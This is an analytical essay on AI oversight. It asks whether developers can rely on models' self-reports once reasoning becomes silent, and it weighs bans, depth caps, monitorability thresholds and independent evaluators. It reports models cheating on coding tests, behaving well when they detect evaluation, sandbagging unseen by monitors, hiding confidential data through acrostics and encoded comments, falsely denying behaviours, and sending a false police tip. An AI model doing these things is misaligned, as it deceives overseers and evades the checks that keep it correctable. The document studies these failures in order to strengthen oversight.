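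Methods that work on lies a model has been told to tell may therefore fail on lies it has learned to tell, which is a reason for caution about Li and colleagues' near-perfect result. Cooney and colleagues got their best score on the trained liars, 0.82, from a judge that read the written reasoning. That comparison favours the judge, because they kept only examples in which the secret appeared in the reasoning. But they had little choice, since the reasoning was their main evidence that a model was lying.

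### When a model recognises a test

All these tests can mislead if the model recognises them and behaves differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Cheating in the programming tasks fell from 74% among versions released in the first half of 2026 to 45% among later ones. Claude Opus 5 cheated once in 60 runs and reported the faulty test every time. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that some newer models may have recognised that they were being tested. They point out that if a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, it is hiding its rule-breaking rather than reducing it.

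Suppose a model always confesses when it recognises a test and confesses 40% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the developer's tests, its measured confession rate will be 88%. If it mistakes only 5% of real tasks for tests, its rate in real use will be 43%. More tests of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. The single confession that lowered the chance of concealment from 10% to 2.3% would have left it at 10% if a concealing model had recognised the test and confessed as readily as an honest one.

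Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks, but they also need to know whether the model still recognises them. Korbak and colleagues say that reading a model's written reasoning can show when its behaviour in a test may not match its behaviour in use. A developer could ask a silently reasoning model whether it had suspected a test, but the answer would be another self-report.

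### Why errors become harder to notice after the switch

While a model still writes out its reasoning, overseers can compare its later account with what it wrote at the time, but this check is imperfect. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models and found that all of them sometimes followed a simple hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. When a hint took substantial work to use, all but one of the models rarely did this. The need to do such work doesn't constrain a self-report, because the model has already finished it by the time it writes the report.

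Suppose a model makes 30 false reports a month and its written reasoning exposes 70% of them, so overseers find 21. After a switch to silent reasoning, overseers can check only the model's actions, which expose 10%, so they find 3. The developer would see known false reports fall by 86% and might take this for progress. If the model then made twice as many false reports, overseers would find 6, still far fewer than before the switch. If the false reports were mostly about motives, which actions seldom reveal, overseers might find none.

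The developer would also lose a way to make new tests. Cooney and colleagues used written reasoning to confirm that their models knew the truth and were denying it, and the developer couldn't confirm new examples that way. Old examples would remain, but they would come from models that reasoned in words.

One of the researchers' other checks would still work after the switch from written reasoning. They asked the model that believed its user was a woman to translate into French a sentence about going to the bakery. The model wrote "je suis allée", the form a female speaker would use, which revealed a belief it denied when asked directly. Developers could design more tasks whose results depend on a hidden belief or aim, but they would first have to guess what the model might be hiding.

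### Running both versions and going back

A developer could delay the loss of written reasoning by continuing to run a version of the model that reasons in writing alongside the silent one, and giving both the same tasks. The comparison would show whether overseers were finding less misbehaviour in the silent version, but not what that version was thinking in any particular run, because the other version's transcript doesn't record it. If monitors found cheating in 3% of the written version's runs and the silent version reported cheating in 1% of its own, the silent version might be cheating less or leaving some of its cheating unreported.

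Tasks like the ones with a faulty test can help separate these possibilities, because the finished code shows whether the model cheated. The developer could then compare each version's confessions with its cheating. But Feng and colleagues found large differences between models trained in the same way, so comparing one model that reasons in writing with one that reasons silently wouldn't show that silent reasoning had caused the difference. The developer would need several of each, which is affordable for small models but very expensive for the largest.

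Some designs let a model switch between silent and written reasoning. A developer could have such a model write out its reasoning on a random share of real tasks and compare its behaviour and reports across the two modes. This would provide continuing evidence from real use. The main weakness is that the model may be able to tell which mode it is in and behave better when writing.

Continued tests with planted behaviours would cover some of what these comparisons miss, because the developer knows what it planted whether or not the model writes anything down. However, models may report planted behaviours more readily than ones they acquired by themselves. In tests by Shenoy and colleagues, models reported two behaviours 22% and 26% of the time when these were planted after the adapter was trained, but 8% and 10% of the time when they had been in the underlying model from the start. Developers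 should therefore plant behaviours by several methods and at different stages of training, and use new ones for each version. They should also test unaltered models to measure false reports.

Before the switch, the developer should also write down what would make it return to written reasoning. It might set a minimum confession rate for planted cases, or decide that one confirmed false denial about a safety control is enough. OpenAI's October incident would have met the second condition. The developer should set these conditions early because every later failure will have a possible innocent explanation. In OpenAI's case that explanation is over-persistence, and it might well be correct. But a developer that has already built products on the silent model will be tempted to accept such explanations too easily.

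A developer that must return to written reasoning when it finds a serious enough false report may never find one, because it can no longer see most false reports. Permission to rely on self-reports should therefore expire with each new version, or after a set number of months, unless new tests support renewing it. The developer also needs to keep updating a version of the model that reasons in writing. Otherwise that version will fall behind within a few releases, and returning to it will mean giving up abilities that customers depend on.

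## Should the rule be a ban, a cap, a threshold or case-by-case judgement?

A developer that decides in advance what would make it return to written reasoning binds only itself. Many of the people who argued about Astra in September 2026 wanted a rule that every leading developer would follow. There are four main candidates, including the approach of the 2025 cross-lab paper.

| Rule | Evidence the developer produces | Main cost | Easiest way round it |
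|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier model with extensive latent reasoning | A description of the design | Loses a silent design even if it would be safe | Argue about what "extensive" means |
| A cap on opaque serial depth | A calculation from the design | Blocks some harmless designs and misses other causes of silent reasoning | Count unreadable steps as readable |
| A minimum monitorability score | Test results for every model | Heavy testing, and ordinary models may fail too | Test under the most flattering conditions |
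| A documented judgement for each model | Whatever the developer thinks relevant | Outsiders have to trust the developer's judgement | Accept a small loss every time |

### A ban

Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said he would love the leading laboratories to jointly commit to never training a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model. Jasmine Wang, another author of the 2025 paper, called for a "multilab commitment/standard to avoid neuralese". Either commitment would amount to a ban. Developers could follow it before they had any test results, and they couldn't get an exemption by making a clever safety argument.

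It is hard to decide what to ban, because every transformer does some reasoning silently within a single pass. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon exaggerated this point by remarking that any computation inside a model is already neuralese. Korbak himself didn't think Astra had crossed the line, although it reportedly uses recurrent depth. A ban on all recurrence would be clearer, but it would forbid a 50-layer model that runs its layers twice and allow an ordinary 100-layer model with about the same opaque depth.

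A permanent ban could also make developers keep the less effective of two safeguards. If a tool exposed 95% of sabotage by a silent model, and the written reasoning of a comparable model exposed 70%, developers would still have to keep the written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues had this sort of problem in mind in 2025 when they warned against unconditional commitments to preserve written reasoning as it is.

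A ban that ends once a developer meets a published standard would avoid the problem. Somebody would still have to write the standard, but until then the burden of proof would fall on the developer that wanted its model to reason silently.

### A cap on depth

Jakub Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's resembles a cap, but it describes present models and does not limit later ones. A developer can calculate opaque serial depth from a model's design, so a cap could stop an unsuitable model before any money is spent on training it.

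The cap would have to be a fixed number. If each model could be twice as deep as the one before, the fifth new model could be 32 times as deep as the original. Developers would also need to agree on which steps count as readable. That choice greatly affects the measured depth of a model like DiffusionGemma, and a developer close to the cap would have a strong incentive to call the intermediate drafts readable. The cap should also apply to whole systems, because otherwise two models could each stay under it while passing unreadable vectors back and forth.

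Even a well-drafted cap would not have prevented most of what happened with Astra. According to OpenAI's system card, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take humans 30.9 minutes without writing anything down, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is more than an eightfold increase, yet Astra is at most twice as deep as a model from 2023. Even if half of the increase came from problems Astra had seen in training, its figure would still be almost five times Sol's.

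A cap would still let developers improve silent reasoning by making better models of the same depth. It would be worth having anyway, because it would rule out the most drastic change, a model that takes a thousand silent reasoning steps before it writes a word.

### A minimum score

A minimum monitorability score is the most direct way to address what overseers care about. It would exclude an ordinary transformer that had become hard to monitor and allow a silent model that overseers could monitor well by other means. Micah Carroll of OpenAI argued in September that it should be in everyone's interest to agree on "shared bounds for monitorability". Guan and colleagues have released most of their datasets and their scoring code, so rival developers could at least start from the same tests.

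A model's score on those tests can depend heavily on the reasoning effort the developer chooses. Astra trails Sol by more when it writes less, and at medium effort it scored lower than Sol on almost every test. A developer could therefore pass by testing at high effort and then let customers use the model at medium effort.

The choice of monitor matters too. Astra scored below Sol when monitors read only the models' reasoning, and generally when they saw everything, but above Sol when they saw only actions. In one test, both models smuggled confidential figures into a document. Sol tended to use subtle methods such as acrostics, while Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments. Astra scored better in that test because it was worse at hiding the violation, as OpenAI acknowledges, but the next model might hide it well.

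An average score can hide a failure on one test. If a model scores 0.77 on nine tests and 0.07 on a tenth, its average is 0.70. If the tenth test is for sandbagging, the developer could meet a minimum average of 0.70 with a model that can deliberately fail its safety tests unnoticed. A threshold rule would therefore need a separate minimum for each serious kind of misbehaviour.

A model may also be able to mislead the people measuring it. OpenAI told Astra to make itself more or less monitorable during impossible coding tasks. When Astra tried to be less monitorable, the monitor caught less of its cheating, but telling it to be more monitorable didn't help the monitor catch more. Sol's results hardly changed with the instructions. Astra's results suggest that it couldn't make itself more monitorable than usual, but a model like it could still reason openly in tests and less openly in real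 use.

For this reason, the minimum should also apply when the model is trying to evade the monitor. OpenAI told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate mistakes and less than 11% of Astra's. Astra would fail almost any sensible minimum on that test. The minimum could therefore stop a developer from releasing a model whose architecture had little to do with the problem. That is a real drawback, but the model is just as hard to oversee whatever the cause.

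A cap on depth and a minimum monitorability score would work better together than either would alone. The developer would apply the cap before training, then test the model against the minimum score before using it. The test could catch losses of monitorability that the cap doesn't prevent.

### Judging each model separately

The 2025 paper leaves developers to weigh the evidence about each model and document their decisions. This is the most flexible approach, and it lets developers take into account that a model may be slightly harder to monitor but much better behaved.

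OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That is earlier than a system card but late for a decision about architecture, because the developer has normally chosen the design and trained the base model by then. OpenAI also describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", so developers shouldn't be expected to have them yet.

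Ryan Greenblatt and Neel Nanda worried more about gradual escalation than about the small step in Astra. Case-by-case judgement does little to prevent such escalation unless developers also compare each model with a fixed past standard.

There is also a problem with the evidence developers would use to justify a loss. OpenAI justified releasing Astra partly by citing its better results on alignment tests. But Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, found mentions of being evaluated in the model's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

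Apollo could measure this awareness because Astra wrote it down. A developer that gives up written reasoning therefore also makes it harder to interpret the tests meant to compensate for the loss.

### Is readable reasoning worth protecting?

Joshua Achiam argued that written reasoning is too brittle a safeguard to coordinate everyone around, an objection that applies to any rule built on it. When Yo Shavit told him that a safeguard's eventual failure was no reason to break it early, Achiam answered that such coordination was about as bad a strategy as he could imagine and called it "a fundamentally unsound basis for safety". Shavit replied that a body of research, much of it by OpenAI researchers, measures how well the method works and how far people can rely on it.

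The events of 2026 give each of them some support. Written reasoning quickly became less informative, as Achiam would have predicted. But OpenAI's tests detected the decline, and people can use a fragile safeguard sensibly if they can tell when it is failing. Achiam's argument therefore counts against basing a safety plan permanently on readable reasoning, but not against using that reasoning while it remains readable.

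Roon agreed with Achiam that written reasoning would break "in the future, not now", but thought developers must preserve monitorability somehow. Roon expected interpretability to make this possible, and predicted that within a year monitors based on models' internals would be at least as good as those that read written reasoning. This was a personal opinion, and roon said it wasn't the view of OpenAI's alignment team.

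Greenblatt doubted that strong, working interpretability would arrive within a year. He pointed out that monitors that read a model's internals might come to outperform those that read its written reasoning only because written reasoning had lost nearly all its value. He also found it "spooky" to rely on some AI systems to decode the internal states of others.

Both forecasts favour keeping written reasoning for the next year. If roon is right, a developer that keeps it until the new monitors arrive loses some months, but if Greenblatt is right, a developer that abandons it now will have nothing comparable to replace it. Roon's forecast would also give little support for relying on self-reports, since it concerns tools for examining a model from outside.

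### OpenAI's unnamed limit

OpenAI's rule combines a threshold with case-by-case judgement. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised a limit on how far monitoring could deteriorate, and said it would go past that limit only with "new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization". OpenAI therefore accepts that monitoring could become too poor for it to proceed. The promise also implies that Astra itself is acceptable, since it covers only later decline.

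OpenAI gave no number for the limit, and didn't say which test it would use or whether the limit applies when a model is trying to evade the monitor. It's also unclear what "not accept" would mean in practice. OpenAI might stop training the model, keep it for internal use or only restrict who can buy access.

The promise also covers monitoring in general. Just before making it, OpenAI says that monitorability "need not be via CoT monitoring" and could come from activation monitoring (reading a model's internal numbers), confessions (a kind of self-report) or a combination of methods. OpenAI could therefore let written reasoning deteriorate, add confessions, and conclude that monitoring as a whole hadn't got worse. It wouldn't need the exception for new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization.

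If monitoring fell below the limit, OpenAI could still argue that confessions qualify under that exception. But a confession is poor evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations, because honest confessing must itself carry over. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training on school-level facts led a model to admit to secret aims, which gives some reason to hope that honesty carries over well. However, detectors that worked on models instructed to lie did much worse on models trained to lie.

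Confessions could reasonably count if OpenAI had checked them against planted behaviours unlike anything in the confession training, including behaviours the model had a reason to hide. A record with no known false confessions or denials wouldn't be enough. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI made the same point about its alignment tests in a note added to the card: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

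Pachocki is more hopeful, and gives confessions as an example of training monitors "with direct access to network internals". That access is an advantage over an outside monitor that reads only text. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a model could have a clear internal trace of a planted idea and still deny that an idea had been planted.

OpenAI said in September that it would share more about its approach in the coming months. It has since proposed a lot but hasn't named the limit. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of that post, OpenAI wants developers' first shared check to be about monitorability but leaves open the threshold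 and how to pass.

Pachocki proposed a numerical scale for capability in an essay on 22 November. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that the scale uses a base model's perplexity on private code that OpenAI kept out of training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Its logarithm was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematics problems when it fell to about 0.76. Under the proposal, developers wouldn't cross a first limit on this scale until their monitoring had reached a concrete milestone. The scale can be used to decide when a developer must stop, but the system card doesn't give a figure for the milestone that would let it continue.

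Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. He pointed out that the figures aren't comparable because each company measures perplexity on its own code, and warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to do more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both score about 0.904 on the perplexity scale, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference came from training after the base model was finished.

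A perplexity limit could miss silent reasoning in the same way. A developer could train a finished base model to reason in hidden states, as the Coconut team did with GPT-2, without changing the base model's perplexity. Kaplan's reply doesn't appear to have included a minimum for monitorability, and no other leading developer seems to have published such a minimum or a cap on opaque depth.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of going back

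While a developer waits for better evidence, it goes without the speed and savings of a silent design, and it may delay more capable models that could be used for defence. Pachocki considers the need to defend against other AI systems the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, though he adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness. That argument supports silent reasoning only if silent designs would provide those defences sooner than other ways of improving a model.

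Competition makes it harder for a developer to wait. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". So a company can hold back alone for a while, but probably not indefinitely. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* is sceptical that all the frontier developers will agree on how to slow down together. A narrow agreement about architecture might be easier to reach than one about capability, because developers could still improve their models in other ways.

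Returning to written reasoning after a change of architecture could be harder than delaying the change. Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, warned that groups of agents might come to communicate in neuralese because it is more efficient, and that returning to models that think in natural language would then be hugely expensive. A developer can run a looped model with fewer loops, but the model may not work well that way. A model that Geiping and colleagues trained with about 32 loops solved no school mathematics problems when run with only one loop. The developer would probably have to train a replacement.

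Suppose, using invented figures, that a silent design would earn a developer an extra $1 billion in its first year, that returning to written reasoning later would cost $4 billion, and that a year of testing would settle whether overseers could monitor the design. Waiting for the test results is then worthwhile if the chance that overseers couldn't monitor it is above 25%, because a quarter of $4 billion is $1 billion. If an unmonitorable model would also do $16 billion of harm before the developer replaced it, the total loss would be $20 billion, and waiting would be worthwhile if that chance were above 5%.

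A year of testing might not settle the question, which weakens the case for waiting. But a developer that had already switched might not notice that self-reports were failing, and the harm would then last longer than a year. The $1 billion a developer would give up by waiting also depends on what rivals do, because part of it is business it would win from competitors or avoid losing to them. If all the leading developers waited, each would give up only the value of the design itself.

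## Who should judge whether the evidence is enough?

If developers agreed to wait for better evidence, someone would have to decide when the evidence was good enough. At present, each developer decides for itself. It chooses the tests, runs most of them and judges the results, after spending a lot of money on a design it hopes will pass.

### What a judge would need

A tester judging a model's self-reports would need deeper access than one testing a chatbot. To check whether a report is true, the tester has to change the model's hidden states and see whether the report changes with them, which requires direct control of the model. The tester also has to train secret behaviours into copies of the model, compare it with a version that reasons in writing, and read records of its real work. This access has to cover models that a company uses only internally, because those can do harm before anyone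 outside the company knows they exist.

The work also takes skill and time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. If they only checked self-reports, and each check took four hours, they could complete about 1,000 checks. A perfect record on 1,000 cases where the model had something to disclose would support a failure rate of at most about 0.3%. That would be useful evidence about one version of one model, but far less than the most serious risks require.

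The judge needs the power to publish, because otherwise outsiders see only the results the developer wants them to see, and the power to stop a release, because otherwise the developer can ignore the judge. None of the current candidates has everything on this list.

| Possible judge | Access | Freedom to publish | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Fullest | Only with the employer's permission | Can object, but executives decide |
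| Evaluators working inside the company | Partial, by agreement | Yes, after redactions | None |
| Outside reviewers of the company's findings | What the company shares | Yes, except for secrets | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Before release, by agreement | Yes, in its own reports | None |
| EU AI Office | Developers' reports, and more on demand | Limited by confidentiality | Yes, through the European Commission |
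| Auditors under the White House accord | Not yet known | Not yet known | None that the companies have announced |

### The people who built the model

A developer's staff know the most about its models and sometimes publish unwelcome results. OpenAI's researchers measured the decline in Astra's monitorability and reported it in the system card. An outsider might not have known which tests to run or had the computing power to run them.

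But the same people have a conflict of interest, because their pay, shares and careers depend on the company. Even an honest researcher will usually look for a fault in the test after a disappointing result, and may look less hard after a good one. A careless test of self-reports tends to make the new method look as good as the old one, so that habit alone could produce a false pass.

Staff also need to be able to disagree with their employer without losing their jobs. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on this subject and co-written the 2025 cross-lab paper. Korbak had helped look for the cause of Astra's decline, and in September he had publicly disputed the claim that the model was unmonitorable.

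OpenAI said an investigation found that the safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), but it didn't disclose what they were.

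Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and wrote on social media, "Talking to METR was my job." According to Korbak, OpenAI cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR as the reason for the dismissal, but only verbally.

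Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to prevent a loss of monitorability. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which OpenAI had given Wang access to for recruiting. The letter says the IT department failed to remove the access when asked. Wang then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

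All three denied leaking the story about Astra's architecture to The Information. They wrote that the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for unmonitorable designs.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that policies for the Hugging Face inquiry "were being developed in real time", so an employee could have broken a rule while doing what seemed to be the job. But a company also has legitimate secrets, and doing safety work doesn't entitle employees to share them. Without knowing which rules OpenAI thinks the three broke, outsiders can't tell how much of each account is true.

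Whoever is right, anyone at OpenAI who is asked to judge a silent design now has reason to be careful about discussing doubts with an outside evaluator. If the company set out clearly how staff may work with such groups, as requested in the letter, it would help honest employees in either case and make real breaches easier to prove.

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board, ranks above the staff. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, describes safety decisions as the one narrow area where the nonprofit kept full control after OpenAI's restructuring. The committee therefore appears to have real power to judge whether the evidence is enough. The group doubts that the committee has the staff and access to use that power well, though it concedes that much of the relevant information isn't public.

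### A review that already happened

An outside organization has already checked a developer's evidence on monitorability. OpenAI discovered that in part of its reinforcement learning, the automated graders could read the written reasoning of the models they were scoring, one of the risks that the 2025 paper had warned about. OpenAI investigated, concluded that the mistake probably hadn't done much harm, and showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, which then wrote *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

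OpenAI's two main arguments were that seeing the reasoning had made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability scores had stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability score unaffected, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, estimating that this evidence removed 80% of the extra worry about deploying the affected models. The remaining worry was that an effect could be too rare for the tests to detect. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the runs that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked it down only in those runs. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's runs, so this would have happened in about 15 runs per million. (The review gives 150, a multiplication error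 that doesn't affect the argument.) The model might then learn not to mention its aims. Its reasoning on every other subject would reveal as much as before, so its monitorability score wouldn't change.

The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%. To lower that estimate, an outsider would have to know how much training it takes for such weak pressure to change a model, and how much training OpenAI had done. OpenAI treats the amount of training it did as a commercial secret. Its staff also told Redwood that they thought the scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

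OpenAI had run experiments that deliberately put pressure on models' reasoning. In all but one case, it used more affected samples than any released model had received. The features it measured didn't change much, and the reviewer found this convincing for those features. But OpenAI didn't measure a model's willingness to mention bad aims, which might be easier to change.

So the case looked stronger the more the reader trusted OpenAI. It was very reasonable if the reader gave the company the benefit of the doubt wherever it hadn't shown its evidence, and somewhat weaker if the reader counted only the evidence it had shown. If OpenAI might have selected evidence to suit its conclusion, the reviewer found the post "absolutely not convincing".

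The exchange improved the evidence, because OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions by adding to its post. But Redwood worked from a document it had received about a week earlier, and it had no authority over models already in use. Redwood also said it would like to do more reviews like this, which gives it a mild reason to stay on good terms with developers.

A review of self-reports would face a worse version of the same difficulty. The most important failure is a rare, specific omission that doesn't change the average score. In this case, somebody at OpenAI could at least search old transcripts for mentions of power, but if a model had reasoned silently, there would be none to search.

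### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to work mostly on the developer's terms. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had the final say over which of the evaluators' findings went into its system cards. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based its conclusion partly on OpenAI's assertions about how it had trained the model. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got a version of the model that showed its raw reasoning, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

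Access improved during 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that it had omitted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

Anthropic later pledged to bring in independent evaluators with "employee-level access", according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to give such access to teams that could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments".

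Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised something similar on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot is much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

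Mowshowitz describes the four groups' different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors missed, and may also test the monitors. Transluce will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception. One of Apollo's four questions is whether overseers could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its developers. Anyone judging a model designed to reason silently would have to answer a similar question.

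Goodfire has the most relevant skill for latent reasoning because it specialises in reading models' internals, but it is also the least independent of OpenAI. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down.

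The rules on publication are better than giving OpenAI a simple right of approval. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't use what employees tell it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This guards against gossip, but an engineer's private doubts about a model's self-reports might never reach the public.

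Transluce has editorial control of its report, takes no payment from OpenAI and will say which requests for access the company refused. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI built a model that reasons silently for its own research, and Transluce found that the model's self-reports were false, the public wouldn't learn this from Transluce. The unredacted findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of OpenAI and is also the last appeal in disputes about access.

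OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less sense for unreliable self-reports, because fixing them may require retraining the model. If a version of a model stays in service for 60 days, the 90-day delay common in software security would postpone the warning until after that version had been retired. A short, fixed limit on the delay would be better, with immediate notice that a serious finding exists.

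Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed over the assessment's scope. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke of Apollo said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Whichever side is right, OpenAI controls what Apollo sees, even though it is the company being assessed.

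Investigators can also get good access too late. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that they could never question the main model. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could still work from about 1,300 transcripts. If the model had reasoned silently, they would have needed the model itself, so a developer that wants to rely on self-reports should have to keep every version it has used in working order.

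### Public bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute has the technical skill to judge the evidence, doesn't sell models and publishes its own findings. Its tests supplied some of the best evidence of declining monitorability. But it depends on developers to give it models early enough, and with Astra it had too little time to finish its agentic tests of monitorability, in which a model uses tools to work through a task. Those tests come closer to the settings where overseers most need to know what a model is planning. OpenAI released Astra anyway, and the institute had no power to delay the release.

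A judge with the power to delay a release could have insisted on finishing the test. For a judge without that power, a sensible rule is to treat an unfinished test as missing evidence and say so prominently, so that a developer can't gain by handing over a model late.

The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers but less of a record in this kind of testing. It receives the monitorability reports that Constantin mentioned during the dispute over Astra, but the code of practice covers the subject only briefly. Under the code, developers should report information relevant to whether their safeguards work, such as a chain of thought becoming less legible to people. The code sets no minimum score and doesn't define an adequate replacement.

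Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The Act lets the European Commission, which includes the office, demand documents, examine a model and, if the risk is serious enough, have it restricted or withdrawn from the European market. The office could therefore ask a developer for its evidence on self-reports and reject it. It would need to hire people who can judge the evidence, or borrow them from groups like METR. The filings it receives also aren't generally public, so outside researchers couldn't easily check its decision.

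The United States has so far relied on promises. In the White House accord of September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made four commitments but set no dates for them. In December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, each will form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

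Awkwardly, the auditors will arrive a month before the standards, which the companies will write themselves. A company could write a standard that accepts self-reports on weak evidence, and its auditor could truthfully certify that the company had met it. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

### Proposals for something stronger

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the securities industry regulates American stockbrokers. By September, according to Rubio-Licht, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body to test advanced models before release. This body could pool expertise that no single evaluator has, and apply the same test to every company's designs for silent reasoning. But its members might all want to use such designs,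 and would then share an interest in an easy test.

Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies test each other's models. Rivals have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. A developer would also be reluctant to show a competitor the hidden states of its best model, which a tester has to see to check the model's self-reports.

Others want legal requirements. Pachocki has called for mandatory safety standards, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has argued for legally required audits. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives that would make leading developers admit outside evaluators. A legal duty would stop a company from ending an assessment when it became uncomfortable. It would also bind developers that never signed a pledge.

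Access required by law still wouldn't be enough if the developer could ignore the result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wants measurement standards, a duty to fix faults and a clear division of responsibilities, and warns that assessments could otherwise become "a checkbox exercise". If a model's self-reports failed, its developer would at minimum have to keep written reasoning or withdraw the model from dangerous work until they passed.

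### Accountability after an accident

Accepting self-reports also affects the courts and regulators that later have to deal with a model's actions. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". They open with the summer's incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic agents that sent a false tip to a real police department, and a Google model that hacked several companies.

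To decide who was at fault for the false tip, a court might want to know whether the agent had misread its instructions, followed them, or made up the tip to finish its task. Reasoning written at the time could help the court distinguish these. A self-report would come afterwards from the defendant's own product, which the defendant had trained and could retrain, so the opposing side would be right to ask for better evidence.

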